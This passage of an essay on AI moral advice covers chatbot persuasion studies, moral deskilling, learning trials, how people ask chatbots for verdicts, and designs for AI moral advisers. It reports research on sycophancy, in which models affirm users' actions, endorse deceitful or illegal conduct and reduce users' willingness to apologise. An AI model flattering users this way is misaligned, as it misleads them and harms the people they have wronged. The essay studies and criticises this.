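*D* can't be calculated for someone who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one, because *U* is then 1 and the formula for *D* divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a few people who answered like this. The scores are also coarse, since one changed answer out of 20 can move *U* by 0.1. And they don't measure why people reject a harm, so a participant who doubts that cutting the rope would save anybody can get the same scores as one who is reluctant to kill.

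### How much of the change lasted

Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. The averages below are on a standardised scale, where zero is the average across both groups and all three sessions.

| Chatbot | Leaning | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
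| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

After two weeks, the deontological group had kept 72% of its shift and the utilitarian group 81%. The groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning just after the conversations, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. These later differences are still large for a single session with a chatbot.

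Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontological shifts fade and utilitarian ones are stable, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. But the declines were 0.23 for deontological shifts and 0.16 for utilitarian ones, and with about 60 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether lasting change is growth

Lyu and colleagues infer from the persistence that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. They contrast this with compliance, in which people say what the situation seems to demand but privately keep their old view. The follow-up is decent evidence against compliance, since the chatbot had been gone for two weeks.

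It is weaker evidence that people understood anything. The dilemmas were the same in all three sessions, so a participant could remember having approved of a sacrifice and approve of it again to be consistent. Lyu and colleagues chose the two-week gap partly to limit the effect of memory, but people tend to remember a case better after discussing it, and these participants had discussed every one. Repetition alone can't explain why the groups differed, because both answered the same questions equally often, but each group had different answers to remember.

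Chance also determined which theory each person moved towards. If the two groups moved to opposite verdicts on a dilemma, at most one verdict was right. On Hills's account, nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so at most one group can have come to understand why its verdict was right. Both shifts lasted, so whether a shift lasts can't distinguish growth from error.

It's possible, though, that each group learned to appreciate a consideration it had underrated, even if some people then gave it too much weight. The utilitarian group fits this reading fairly well, since its members became more concerned with outcomes, like Anna, and stayed about as reluctant to do harm. The deontological group fits it less well, because its members seem to have exchanged one consideration for another. In a second study, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations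 higher on deontological leaning than people who had no chatbot, but 0.75 lower on utilitarian leaning.

At least three things could have lasted for two weeks, and they predict different answers to questions that the follow-up didn't ask.

| What lasted | A new dilemma where the same reason applies | A case that weakens the reason | A request to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier answers | Judges as before the chatbot | Judges as before the chatbot | Has little to add to the verdict |
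| A rule taken from the chatbot | Applies the rule | Applies the rule just as firmly | Repeats the chatbot's wording |
| Understanding of a reason | Applies the reason | Gives the reason less weight | Uses new words and can say what counts against it |

For the second column, the climber could ask the guide to cut the rope so that the others can live. Someone who understands the objection to killing him should notice that his consent bears on it, whatever they conclude. For the last column, the researchers could ask people for the best reason on each side, then have raters judge the answers without knowing which chatbot each person talked to. They could also compare the answers with the transcripts to see who reused the chatbot's phrases.

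### From dilemmas to policies

The second study comes closest to testing transfer. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot. After judging the dilemmas, everyone rated on 7-point scales how much they agreed with each of 11 new policies their local government might introduce, and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had not been asked to argue about these policies.

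By raising people's deontological leaning, the deontological chatbot lowered their stated willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The largest estimated effect was on agreement with a right to choose abortion, which fell by about half a point. Agreement with allowing torture when interrogating terrorists fell by 0.31 points, and agreement with enforced quarantine and with a ban on private gun ownership each fell by 0.22. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because two people who both care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do.

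The deontological chatbot's influence extended to questions beyond the original dilemmas, so people weren't just remembering their answers. But they became more negative about legal euthanasia, the death penalty, banning guns and compulsory military service alike. Lyu and colleagues explain this as a preference for leaving things alone, because voting for a new policy feels like doing something that might be wrong, while keeping the old one feels like only allowing it. That looks more like general caution than an understanding of what is wrong with torture. Since every policy was new, the cautious answer was always no. If half of the proposals had been to repeal an existing law, the researchers could have seen whether people were applying a principle or just resisting change.

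Lyu and colleagues calculated these estimates by multiplying the chatbot's effect on people's deontological leaning by the association between that leaning and opposition to each policy. Only the first of these comes from random assignment. The association could arise because cautious people both reject harmful acts and oppose new laws. Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so nobody knows whether this effect lasts.

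### Losing moral skill through lack of practice

A chatbot with excellent views could avoid all these problems and still leave its users worse at judging for themselves. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) argues that information technology could affect moral skills much as twentieth-century machines affected factory skills. Those machines reduced the value of skills that machinists and artisans had spent years acquiring, but created a need for new skills in engineering and office work. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots.

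Applied to moral advice, her argument is a causal chain:

1. People hand moral questions to a machine.
2. They therefore get less practice at noticing what matters, weighing it and deciding.
3. With less practice, their moral skills weaken or never develop.
4. Practical wisdom and good character depend on those skills, so these suffer too.

*Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, a summary of her book, adds that practice changes how people feel. Actions that were once painful or unattractive become easier and eventually enjoyable, which strengthens a person's commitment to improving. If a chatbot writes the message telling the online buyer that the laptop is going to your uncle after all, you miss a small chance to get used to disappointing people honestly.

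The third step covers two kinds of harm: losing a skill and never developing it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves "de-skilling" for the loss of an existing skill. According to the paper, each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable and efficient, but together these decisions erode the skill. In principle, the remedy is simply to resume the practice, but a teenager who has always asked a chatbot has no earlier skill to recover. De-skilling is also supposed to be easy to detect, because a person's performance falls below its earlier level. That works for doctors with earlier assessments, but hardly anyone has a record of how well they judged moral questions five years ago.

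One reply is that people don't need to practise everything. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, imagine Theodore, who wants to save for retirement but doesn't want to learn about investing. They see nothing wrong with him leaving most investment decisions to a human or artificial advisor. But they doubt this reply works as well for ethics. Someone who always deferred to an artificial moral advisor on serious choices, and could only repeat its rationale, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

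Erler and Müller also consider the extended mind thesis, which holds that an external device can become part of a person's mind if it is reliably available, easy to access, and the person more or less automatically accepts what it provides. If Theodore's adviser meets these conditions, its moral reasoning might count as his own. They note that the thesis is controversial. Even if it is true, it is not very reassuring here, because Theodore would lose part of his mind whenever his phone ran out of battery, and automatically accepting the adviser's answers is the habit that worries people about deskilling.

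They find it more promising to deny that advice must replace reasoning. Theodore could consider the adviser's justification before following the advice, or overrule it. This disputes the second step of the chain, and it seems right about some users. How much practice someone loses also depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. If you would have thought about the laptop for an hour, you lose that hour of practice when you get a ready answer, but even a short conversation adds practice if you would otherwise have taken the $300 without thinking about it.

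*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who attend to their own character and judgement may turn the loss of technical skills into a gain in humanistic ones. Vallor's title also allows for "upskilling", though she doubts that current market and cultural forces favour it. The 2026 paper also warns that people may always hand over the same narrow task first and so lose that particular skill. In moral life, that task could be finding the right words for an apology, and a person might become unable to make one while remaining good at deciding whether they owe it.

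### How little direct evidence there is

Researchers have barely studied whether this happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers. Of the 584 that were empirical, only 21 were specifically about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. On moral deskilling, the reviewers found mainly conceptual and narrative work, plus a few systematic reviews. They mention one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest link between AI use and students' development, consistent with a loss of human contact and reflective work.

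That is very little, especially since the reviewers were looking for harm and left out research that found only benefits. They also didn't assess the quality of individual studies. On the other hand, their searches ended in August 2025, and a review of cognition could easily miss work in moral psychology. So the review gives little reason to believe either that chatbots cause moral deskilling or that they don't.

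The best-known field evidence for deskilling of any kind comes from colonoscopy. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after. Critics point out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the doctors did not become significantly worse at finding advanced growths.

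### Learning with AI, then working alone

Controlled trials of learning give firmer evidence, though on a different subject. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then students practised it and took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

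| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the harm from GPT Base mainly to students asking it for solutions and using it as a "crutch". Its mistakes may also have misled them, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

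The exam came right after the practice, so this trial shows that students learned less, not that they lost a skill they had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to showing loss, because its participants were adults who could already do simple fractions. Participants solved a series of fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

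In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. The comparison was somewhat unfair because Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weaker participants reach that minimum. In a second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test given before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% compared with 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

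People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst in the second experiment, solving 65% of the final fraction problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. This fits the idea that getting answers hurts later performance, but participants chose how to use the AI. Those who had access to it but didn't use it solved 89%. They got no more help than the group without AI, so they were probably more capable or more determined from the start, even though the short test beforehand hadn't shown a significant difference.

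Other trials find that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test right afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found that access to AI tools raised later unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations on average.

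Here, too, the way people used AI seemed to matter. Students who had the AI do the work for them submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI, but a week later, writing alone, they had lost that advantage. Only 9% of the students who used AI did this, about six people, so the result is fragile on its own. But Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen people towards better ways of using the same tool, for example by having it withhold answers. In four of the six, those people scored higher on later tests.

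Contractor and Reyes kept study time roughly equal, whereas students at home can use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years and reports that generative AI reduced both study time and learning. The study did not use random assignment. None of this establishes that anyone permanently loses a skill, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says of several of these trials. The trials lasted from minutes to a semester, while Vallor's argument concerns habits formed over years.

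### From maths to moral judgement

The clearest lesson that carries over to moral advice is that how well people do with help is a bad guide to what they can do alone, since GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. Each problem in the Turkish exam resembled a practice problem without repeating it. Lyu and colleagues also tested people alone, but on dilemmas they had already discussed. A moral version of the Turkish exam would pair each dilemma with a new one that depended on the same consideration.

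This would be harder to mark than a fraction problem, which has one right answer, because careful people disagree about the guide and the rope. Researchers could instead score whether people notice the relevant considerations and can explain them. If the effect were as small as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, about 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

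People also deal with promises, favours and insults every day, usually without time to consult a chatbot, whereas most never meet a fraction problem unless someone sets them one. This practice should slow any loss of moral skill. Even if you let the chatbot decide about the laptop, you still have to face your uncle or the online buyer. You may learn from how they react, whereas you learn nothing from handing in a copied answer to a fraction problem.

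Other differences make moral judgement more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues' participants could skip a problem without penalty, and some did so more readily after getting easy answers. Moral questions are often easy to skip too, since a person can avoid thinking about whether they owe somebody an apology. If getting quick answers makes people less willing to stay with a hard question, as the first experiment suggests, the effect could matter more in moral judgement than in arithmetic.

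People would also be less likely to find out that their moral skills had declined. The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned, but they could find out from their exam marks. Someone who has become worse at noticing when they have let a friend down may hear about it only if the friend complains.

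## How people put moral questions to AI, and habits that keep the judgement theirs

How much moral practice people lose by using a chatbot depends partly on how they phrase their questions. Someone who asks "Is it okay to back out of this sale?" leaves the chatbot to weigh the considerations, but someone who asks what to think about before backing out still has to do most of the weighing themselves.

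### Who asks, and why

In October 2026, the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults in a briefing called *The Imitation Game*. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% of them, and 42% of Generation Z adults, use AI chatbots for personal guidance. Of those users, 54% said AI was more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. But these last two figures come from only about 420 people, and they may leave out people who stopped asking chatbots after getting poor advice.

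Moral questions are hard to pick out of such figures because they usually come up as questions about something else. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6% of these, someone asked what they should do in their own life. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Ethics was one of five categories that made up the remaining quarter or so. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so your laptop question would probably have counted as personal finance or relationships.

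Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions to see why people turn to chatbots. They found that people value a chatbot because it is always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and because they don't feel like a burden when they use one. Reddit users may not be typical, but the same attractions apply to moral questions. If you ask your sister about the laptop, she will know that you considered letting down your uncle, who is her uncle too.

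Some people may simply think the advice is good. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that people in a blind test preferred AI advice to Appiah's newspaper column 59.6% of the time. Appiah attributed the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If he is right, the advice will sound sensible to most readers even when their case is unusual.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies with 695 Americans in which more religious people were more open to asking an AI for moral advice. This seems to be mainly because they seek moral guidance from many sources, and AI is one more. They also tended to see AI as having more moral authority, which is less reassuring. Both studies measured openness to asking, which may differ from how often people ask.

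Many LLM users have misgivings. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed American adults in May 2026. They found that 65% had used an LLM in the past week. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. Yet most were positive about their own use overall, and some said they got better advice than their family or friends might have given them. These are people's impressions of their own habits, and chat logs suggest that such impressions are often wrong.

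### Asking to be told

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people word personal questions. They say someone uses an LLM as an oracle when they treat it as an authority on a subjective personal matter. For each of four kinds of task, they pair a role in which the model supplies the answer with one in which it helps the user find an answer. The prompts below apply these roles to the laptop case.

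| Task | The model supplies the answer | The model helps the user find one |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding yourself or others | Interpreter: "Does 'no rush' mean my uncle doesn't really want it?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few things he might mean by 'no rush'?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to sell it online?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see it if I sold it online?" |
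| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Who should I sell it to?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and what might follow from each?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling my uncle the deal is off." | Editor: "Here is my text to my uncle. Make it shorter." |

Visitors to the oracle at Delphi got ambiguous answers, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that they benefited mainly from framing the question and noticing their own reaction to the reply. A coin toss can work the same way if you feel disappointed when it lands on heads and realise what you wanted. Unlike the oracle, an LLM usually gives a specific and confident answer, which leaves the user less to interpret.

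To measure how common each role is, Cheng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort prompts into the eight roles or none. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other. The prompts came from two public datasets. About 60,000 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, after the researchers filtered out those with no personal element. Another 8,526 came from ThoughtTrace, a 2026 dataset.

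In both datasets, more than 90% of the prompts about understanding people or judging right and wrong asked the model for the answer. The share was lower for prompts about choosing what to do (44% and 45%) and about writing (56% and 52%). So people seem least likely to ask for help with their own thinking when the question is moral.

Part of this may just be how people phrase questions, though. People ordinarily start a conversation about right and wrong with "Was I wrong?", even with a friend they intend to argue with, and hardly anyone starts by asking for a range of perspectives. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their roles describe how people ask, not what they do with the answer. Someone can send an Evaluator prompt and then reject the verdict, or send a Deliberator prompt and adopt whichever view comes first.

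To study private use over a longer period, the researchers asked people to donate their ChatGPT or Claude chat histories. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 used AI enough for personal matters to qualify, and 52 completed the study. Their 140,834 messages ran from December 2022 to August 2026. A program labelled the messages, and donors shared only the labels.

The share of oracle prompts rose steadily over this period, with a correlation of 0.80 between time and share, though this doesn't show how large the rise was. Decision-maker and Interpreter prompts became more common, and Strategist prompts became rarer. The WildChat trend was weaker. Interpreter and Evaluator prompts took up a growing share of the personal questions, but only the rise in Interpreter prompts remained when the researchers measured them as a share of all prompts. Both the models and their users changed a great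 deal over these years, so changes in users' habits may explain only part of the trend.

Before the donors saw any results, they ranked the roles they had used AI for by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second, but it came second to last, and they ranked Decision-maker fourth, but it came first. So people who believe they use a chatbot mainly to think things through may be mistaken.

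Most donors were surprised by their results. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Asked what they would change, 19 said they would rely less on AI in this way. Some of this regret may come from the researchers' labels for the two kinds of use, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would be proud of the first. The donors' preferences were also milder than their regrets suggest. 24 wanted an AI to balance direction with support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards support, and 6 leaned towards direction.

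### Why people ask this way

People seem to ask an AI for verdicts partly because of what they think an AI is. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people each discussed a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with an LLM they believed was another participant. Oracle prompts made up 20.0% of the messages sent to the AI and 11.1% of those sent to the supposed human. The models may also have replied differently when playing a human, which could account for some of the gap.

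In the AI group, people who had described AI with a warmer metaphor beforehand were more likely to ask it for an answer. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people treat LLMs as oracles because they see them as both friendly and competent. That would make the habit hard to break, since companies have good reasons to make chatbots seem both.

A model's behaviour also seems to matter. The researchers reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle prompts made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but the challenging chatbot had about the same effect as the flattering one. People increasingly asked the flattering chatbot to interpret things for them, and the challenging one to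 judge them. So a challenging chatbot won't necessarily get its users to think for themselves.

Cheng and colleagues tested two remedies that change how the model replies. The first added a line to each prompt saying what the user wanted. Models gave fewer ready-made verdicts when the line said the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, and more when it said the user wanted a fast answer. When the models had to choose the user's goal themselves, the three commercial ones chose a fast answer about half the time. The second remedy retrained open models on pairs of replies, favouring the reply that left the judgement to the user, and it worked about as well.

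When 200 people compared replies from the original and retrained models, they preferred the original model's on first impression, but the retrained model's when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation". Nobody has yet tested whether such replies change how people reason or what they ask next.

### When the chatbot takes your side

A person who asks for a verdict may also get the one they were hoping for. Models tend to agree with or flatter the user, which is called sycophancy, and a one-sided account makes this easier. Suppose you tell the chatbot that your uncle is relaxed and could easily find another laptop. You don't mention that he has turned down a neighbour's old one because of your offer, perhaps because you don't know. Even a frank adviser would lean your way. Anthropic found conversations in which Claude agreed outright that someone was in the wrong, although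 it had heard only the user's side.

Models also agree with users more than people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When users described harmful actions, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed them 47% of the time, according to Stanford University (2026). In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on every post said that the writer had behaved badly, but the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases, though a popular comment can be wrong.

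You can estimate how little a chatbot's approval should then reassure you. Suppose you ask about 200 disputes and are in the right in 100 of them. The chatbot approves of your conduct in 90 of those, and in 51 of the 100 where you are in the wrong. (Only the 51 comes from the study.) You are therefore right in 90 of the 141 cases it approves, or 64%. If a frank friend also approved in 90 of the cases where you are right, but in only 10 where you are wrong, you would be right in 90 of the 100 cases your friend approved, or 90%.

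Disapproval is more informative. The chatbot would disapprove 59 times, and you would be in the right in only 10 of those cases (17%). If an adviser that usually takes your side says you behaved badly, you should probably listen.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how this agreement affects people in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read an AI reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people each spent eight rounds talking with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

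| Difference after the agreeable AI, on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise, put things right or change | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

These differences may overstate the harm from flattery, because neither experiment compared it with a neutral adviser. In the second, the critical version of GPT-4o was told to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it may have led some participants to judge themselves too harshly. Without a group that had no AI, we can't tell how much of the 1.04-point difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

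In its replies, the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. People may have become less willing to apologise because they were thinking less about the person they had hurt. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't test whether adding the other person's perspective to the replies would reverse the effect.

People also rated the agreeable AI's replies 9% higher in quality, were 13% more inclined to use it again, and called it objective as often as they did the critical one. The Decoder reports that neither a machine-like tone nor telling people that a reply came from an AI weakened the effect. So reminding yourself that you are only talking to a chatbot probably won't help much.

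The models in the preprint date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the personal guidance conversations in its 2026 sample, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in Anthropic's tests on relationship conversations. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude, and its figures can't be compared directly with the 49% because it looked for excessive agreement, while Cheng, Lee and colleagues counted any explicit approval.

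Arguing with a chatbot doesn't reliably make it less sycophantic. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. People may argue more about cases that are hard to judge, so pushing back may not have caused the whole difference. But if a chatbot changes its answer to agree with you after you complain, you can ask yourself whether you gave it a new reason.

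### Working through the laptop question

These findings suggest some habits for people who want advice but want to make the judgement themselves, though nobody has tested the habits as a set. Researchers have tested part of one, asking for considerations before a verdict, but they measured its effect on the model's replies, not on anyone's moral reasoning. The other habits are inferences from the findings.

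Suppose that you would normally have typed this:

> My uncle was going to take my old laptop for $200, but I can get $300 online. He's pretty relaxed and could easily find another one. It's fine to sell it online, right?

This is an Evaluator prompt. In it, you also tell the chatbot what you hope to hear, speak for your uncle, and leave out your promise to him.

One useful habit is to write down what you think, why, and how sure you are before you type anything to the AI. You might write, "Sell it online. I never exactly promised. 65% sure." Seeing "never exactly promised" on paper may already bother you. The note also lets you compare your later view with your first one, which is useful because people misjudge what they would have thought without advice. It won't stop the advice from influencing you, though. Landes and colleagues had people answer the laptop dilemma before giving them advice,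 and people's answers still shifted afterwards. You may also become attached to a view just because you wrote it down.

It's better to leave the note out of your first message. In *Beyond Sycophancy* by Wang and Koch (2026), eight models judged moral dilemmas on a 7-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. If that position was within two points of their own, they moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. If it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. For example, a model that starts at 3 and reads your case for 5 might end up at about 3.8. Some of that movement may be a fair response to your argument, but you can't tell how much unless you first see the model's answer without it.

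Next, ask for considerations instead of a verdict:

> Someone told a relative over lunch that he could have a used laptop for $200, and he said yes. The seller has since found an online buyer who would pay $300. What should the seller consider before deciding? Include anything I may have left out, but don't give a verdict, because I want to work this out for myself.

A recommendation can move people even without good reasons, so it makes sense to look at the reasons first. Zhu and Lazar also found that models seem to cover more of what matters when asked for a list than in an ordinary answer. The last sentence of the prompt has the most direct support, because it closely follows the line that Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues used to get fewer verdicts. The prompt also leaves out which of the two people you are, which should make it harder for the model to flatter you, though it may guess.

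A list can still amount to a verdict if it gives five points for your uncle and one for the buyer. Counting the points is a poor way to weigh them, since one promise can matter more than five conveniences. If you know too little about a subject to tell the good points from the bad ones, you may do better to ask someone you have reason to trust.

Then ask for the other side:

> Now tell this from the relative's point of view, as he might describe it to a friend. Say which parts you are guessing.

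This brings back the person sycophantic replies tend to leave out. The chatbot might suggest that your uncle has stopped looking for a laptop or has told people about the deal. But it has never met him, so these are only possibilities to check. It could also write an equally moving account for someone who doesn't deserve one. A person whose partner threatens them, for example, may already spend too much time imagining the partner's side, and an eloquent defence could lead them to doubt a justified complaint.

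The next step is to close the chat and say aloud what you think and why. People often accept advice that "seems good enough", and explaining it from memory is a stricter check. If you now side with your uncle and the best you can say is "He's family, and he'd be upset", that is a reason, but it leaves out the deal, so you may not yet understand why the deal matters. Some people judge well but explain badly, so one clumsy sentence isn't a reason to change your mind.

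You can test your reason on a changed case, still without the chatbot. If the online offer were $210, you would probably let your uncle have the laptop without hesitating. If it turned out to be a rare model worth $2,000, you might feel you could at least ring him and explain. But he would be at least as upset about losing it, so his being upset can't be your whole reason. Perhaps you owe it to him not to break the agreement behind his back, in which case you could ask him to release you from it. You could do that for $300 too, though neither side of the original question included this option. Not every changed case will be so helpful, and if you invent enough of them, you can find one that excuses almost anything.

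The last step is to talk to your uncle. Only he knows whether he has been counting on the laptop, and only he can release you. If you start with the $300, he may tell you to take the money out of politeness, so it may be better to ask first whether he still wants the laptop and has made any plans around it. With other questions, talking to the person affected could be dangerous or do the harm you are trying to avoid. In those cases, you could ask someone who knows you both and won't automatically take your side. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

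Once you have decided, it can help to reread your note and, if your view has changed, try to name the reason. If the only reason is that the chatbot's answer seemed to favour your uncle, you have deferred to it, and you can decide whether you are happy with that.

All this might take half an hour, which is too long for most questions but makes more sense for decisions that affect somebody else and for the kind of question you keep asking. To identify that kind, you could reread your last twenty personal prompts and count how many asked for a verdict, which is a rough version of what the 52 donors saw. The researchers didn't follow up with the donors, so we don't know whether seeing their own habits changed them. One donor admitted to handing decisions over to AI "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life". Someone like that may find it easier to decide in advance, while calm,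 which questions they will talk over with a person first.

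## How an AI adviser can be designed to prompt reasoning

Someone who is stressed or in a hurry is unlikely to close the chat and think up variations on the case. A designer could build some of that work into the adviser, so that a person who just types a question still has to think about it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this and disagree mainly about how much the adviser should say.

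### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes and colleagues sort artificial moral advisors by how their designers want people to use them. An authority machine is designed for users to accept its verdicts as settled. It asks about your situation only to tailor its advice, then tells you something like "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak". An inspiration machine is designed for users to think through its output. Its most obvious output is an open question, such as why you might choose the vegan pizza.

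An AI adviser doesn't have to ask questions to prompt reasoning. It might explain the doctrine of double effect, which holds that you may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good but may not aim at it, and mention that your answer fits the doctrine. It might even assert that you should eat the steak because it will give you the most pleasure. Many people act on that reason without putting it into words, and seeing it written down may help them decide whether they accept it. Landes and colleagues also mention that professional Go players improved after studying AI programs' moves, which are neither questions nor explanations. Unlike a Go player, who finds out who won, you may never find out whether you treated your uncle fairly.

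Whether users reason about an AI's advice or defer to it depends largely on their attitude, which a designer can influence but can't control. One person reads "keep the deal with your uncle" as an order, and another as a suggestion to argue with.

### A system that decides

The philosopher Eric Dietrich made the most extreme proposal. According to Lara and Deckers (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, he thinks that evolution has left humans unable to be very moral, and that we could build machines that don't each see themselves as the centre of the universe. He concludes that we should build them and let them replace us. Other writers want machines to guide humans rather than replace them.

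Lara and Deckers call this approach exhaustive enhancement. The designer puts in a moral theory, the system collects the facts, and a decision comes out. The system might enforce its decision through a brain implant, or a government might penalise anyone who disobeyed. For the laptop, the whole reply would be:

> Sell it to your uncle for $200.

All that remains for you to do is obey, and with the implant you wouldn't even have to do that.

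Lara and Deckers object that nobody agrees on which moral theory to build into the system. Averaging public opinion doesn't solve this. Researchers at MIT asked more than two million people about dilemmas for driverless cars and found that their judgements varied a good deal between cultures. Lara and Deckers also worry that such a system would end moral progress. If people in the early nineteenth century had built one and obeyed it, they would have made their own views on slavery permanent.

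Lara and Deckers also doubt that a computer could respond to a fact its designers hadn't specified in advance. In their example, Geoff, who has always eaten mussels, finds some unknown animals on a beach that look like mussels. If the animals started talking to him, he might well decide not to cook them. This objection is weaker now, because a current LLM would probably respond to such a fact even if its designers hadn't anticipated it.

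Even if the system always chose correctly, Landes and colleagues would still deny that it improved its users, because the users' motives would stay the same. If it broke down, they would be no better at deciding than before they had it. This is an objection to the system as a means of moral growth, but someone who cares mainly about sparing other people from wrong acts, as Enoch does, could still see a lot in its favour.

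### A system that applies your values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a more modest AI that would monitor conditions that affect moral decisions, make you aware of your biases, and advise you on what to do. You would first choose values from a list and rank them. They argue that because the AI works from your own values, it would respect moral disagreement and increase your autonomy.

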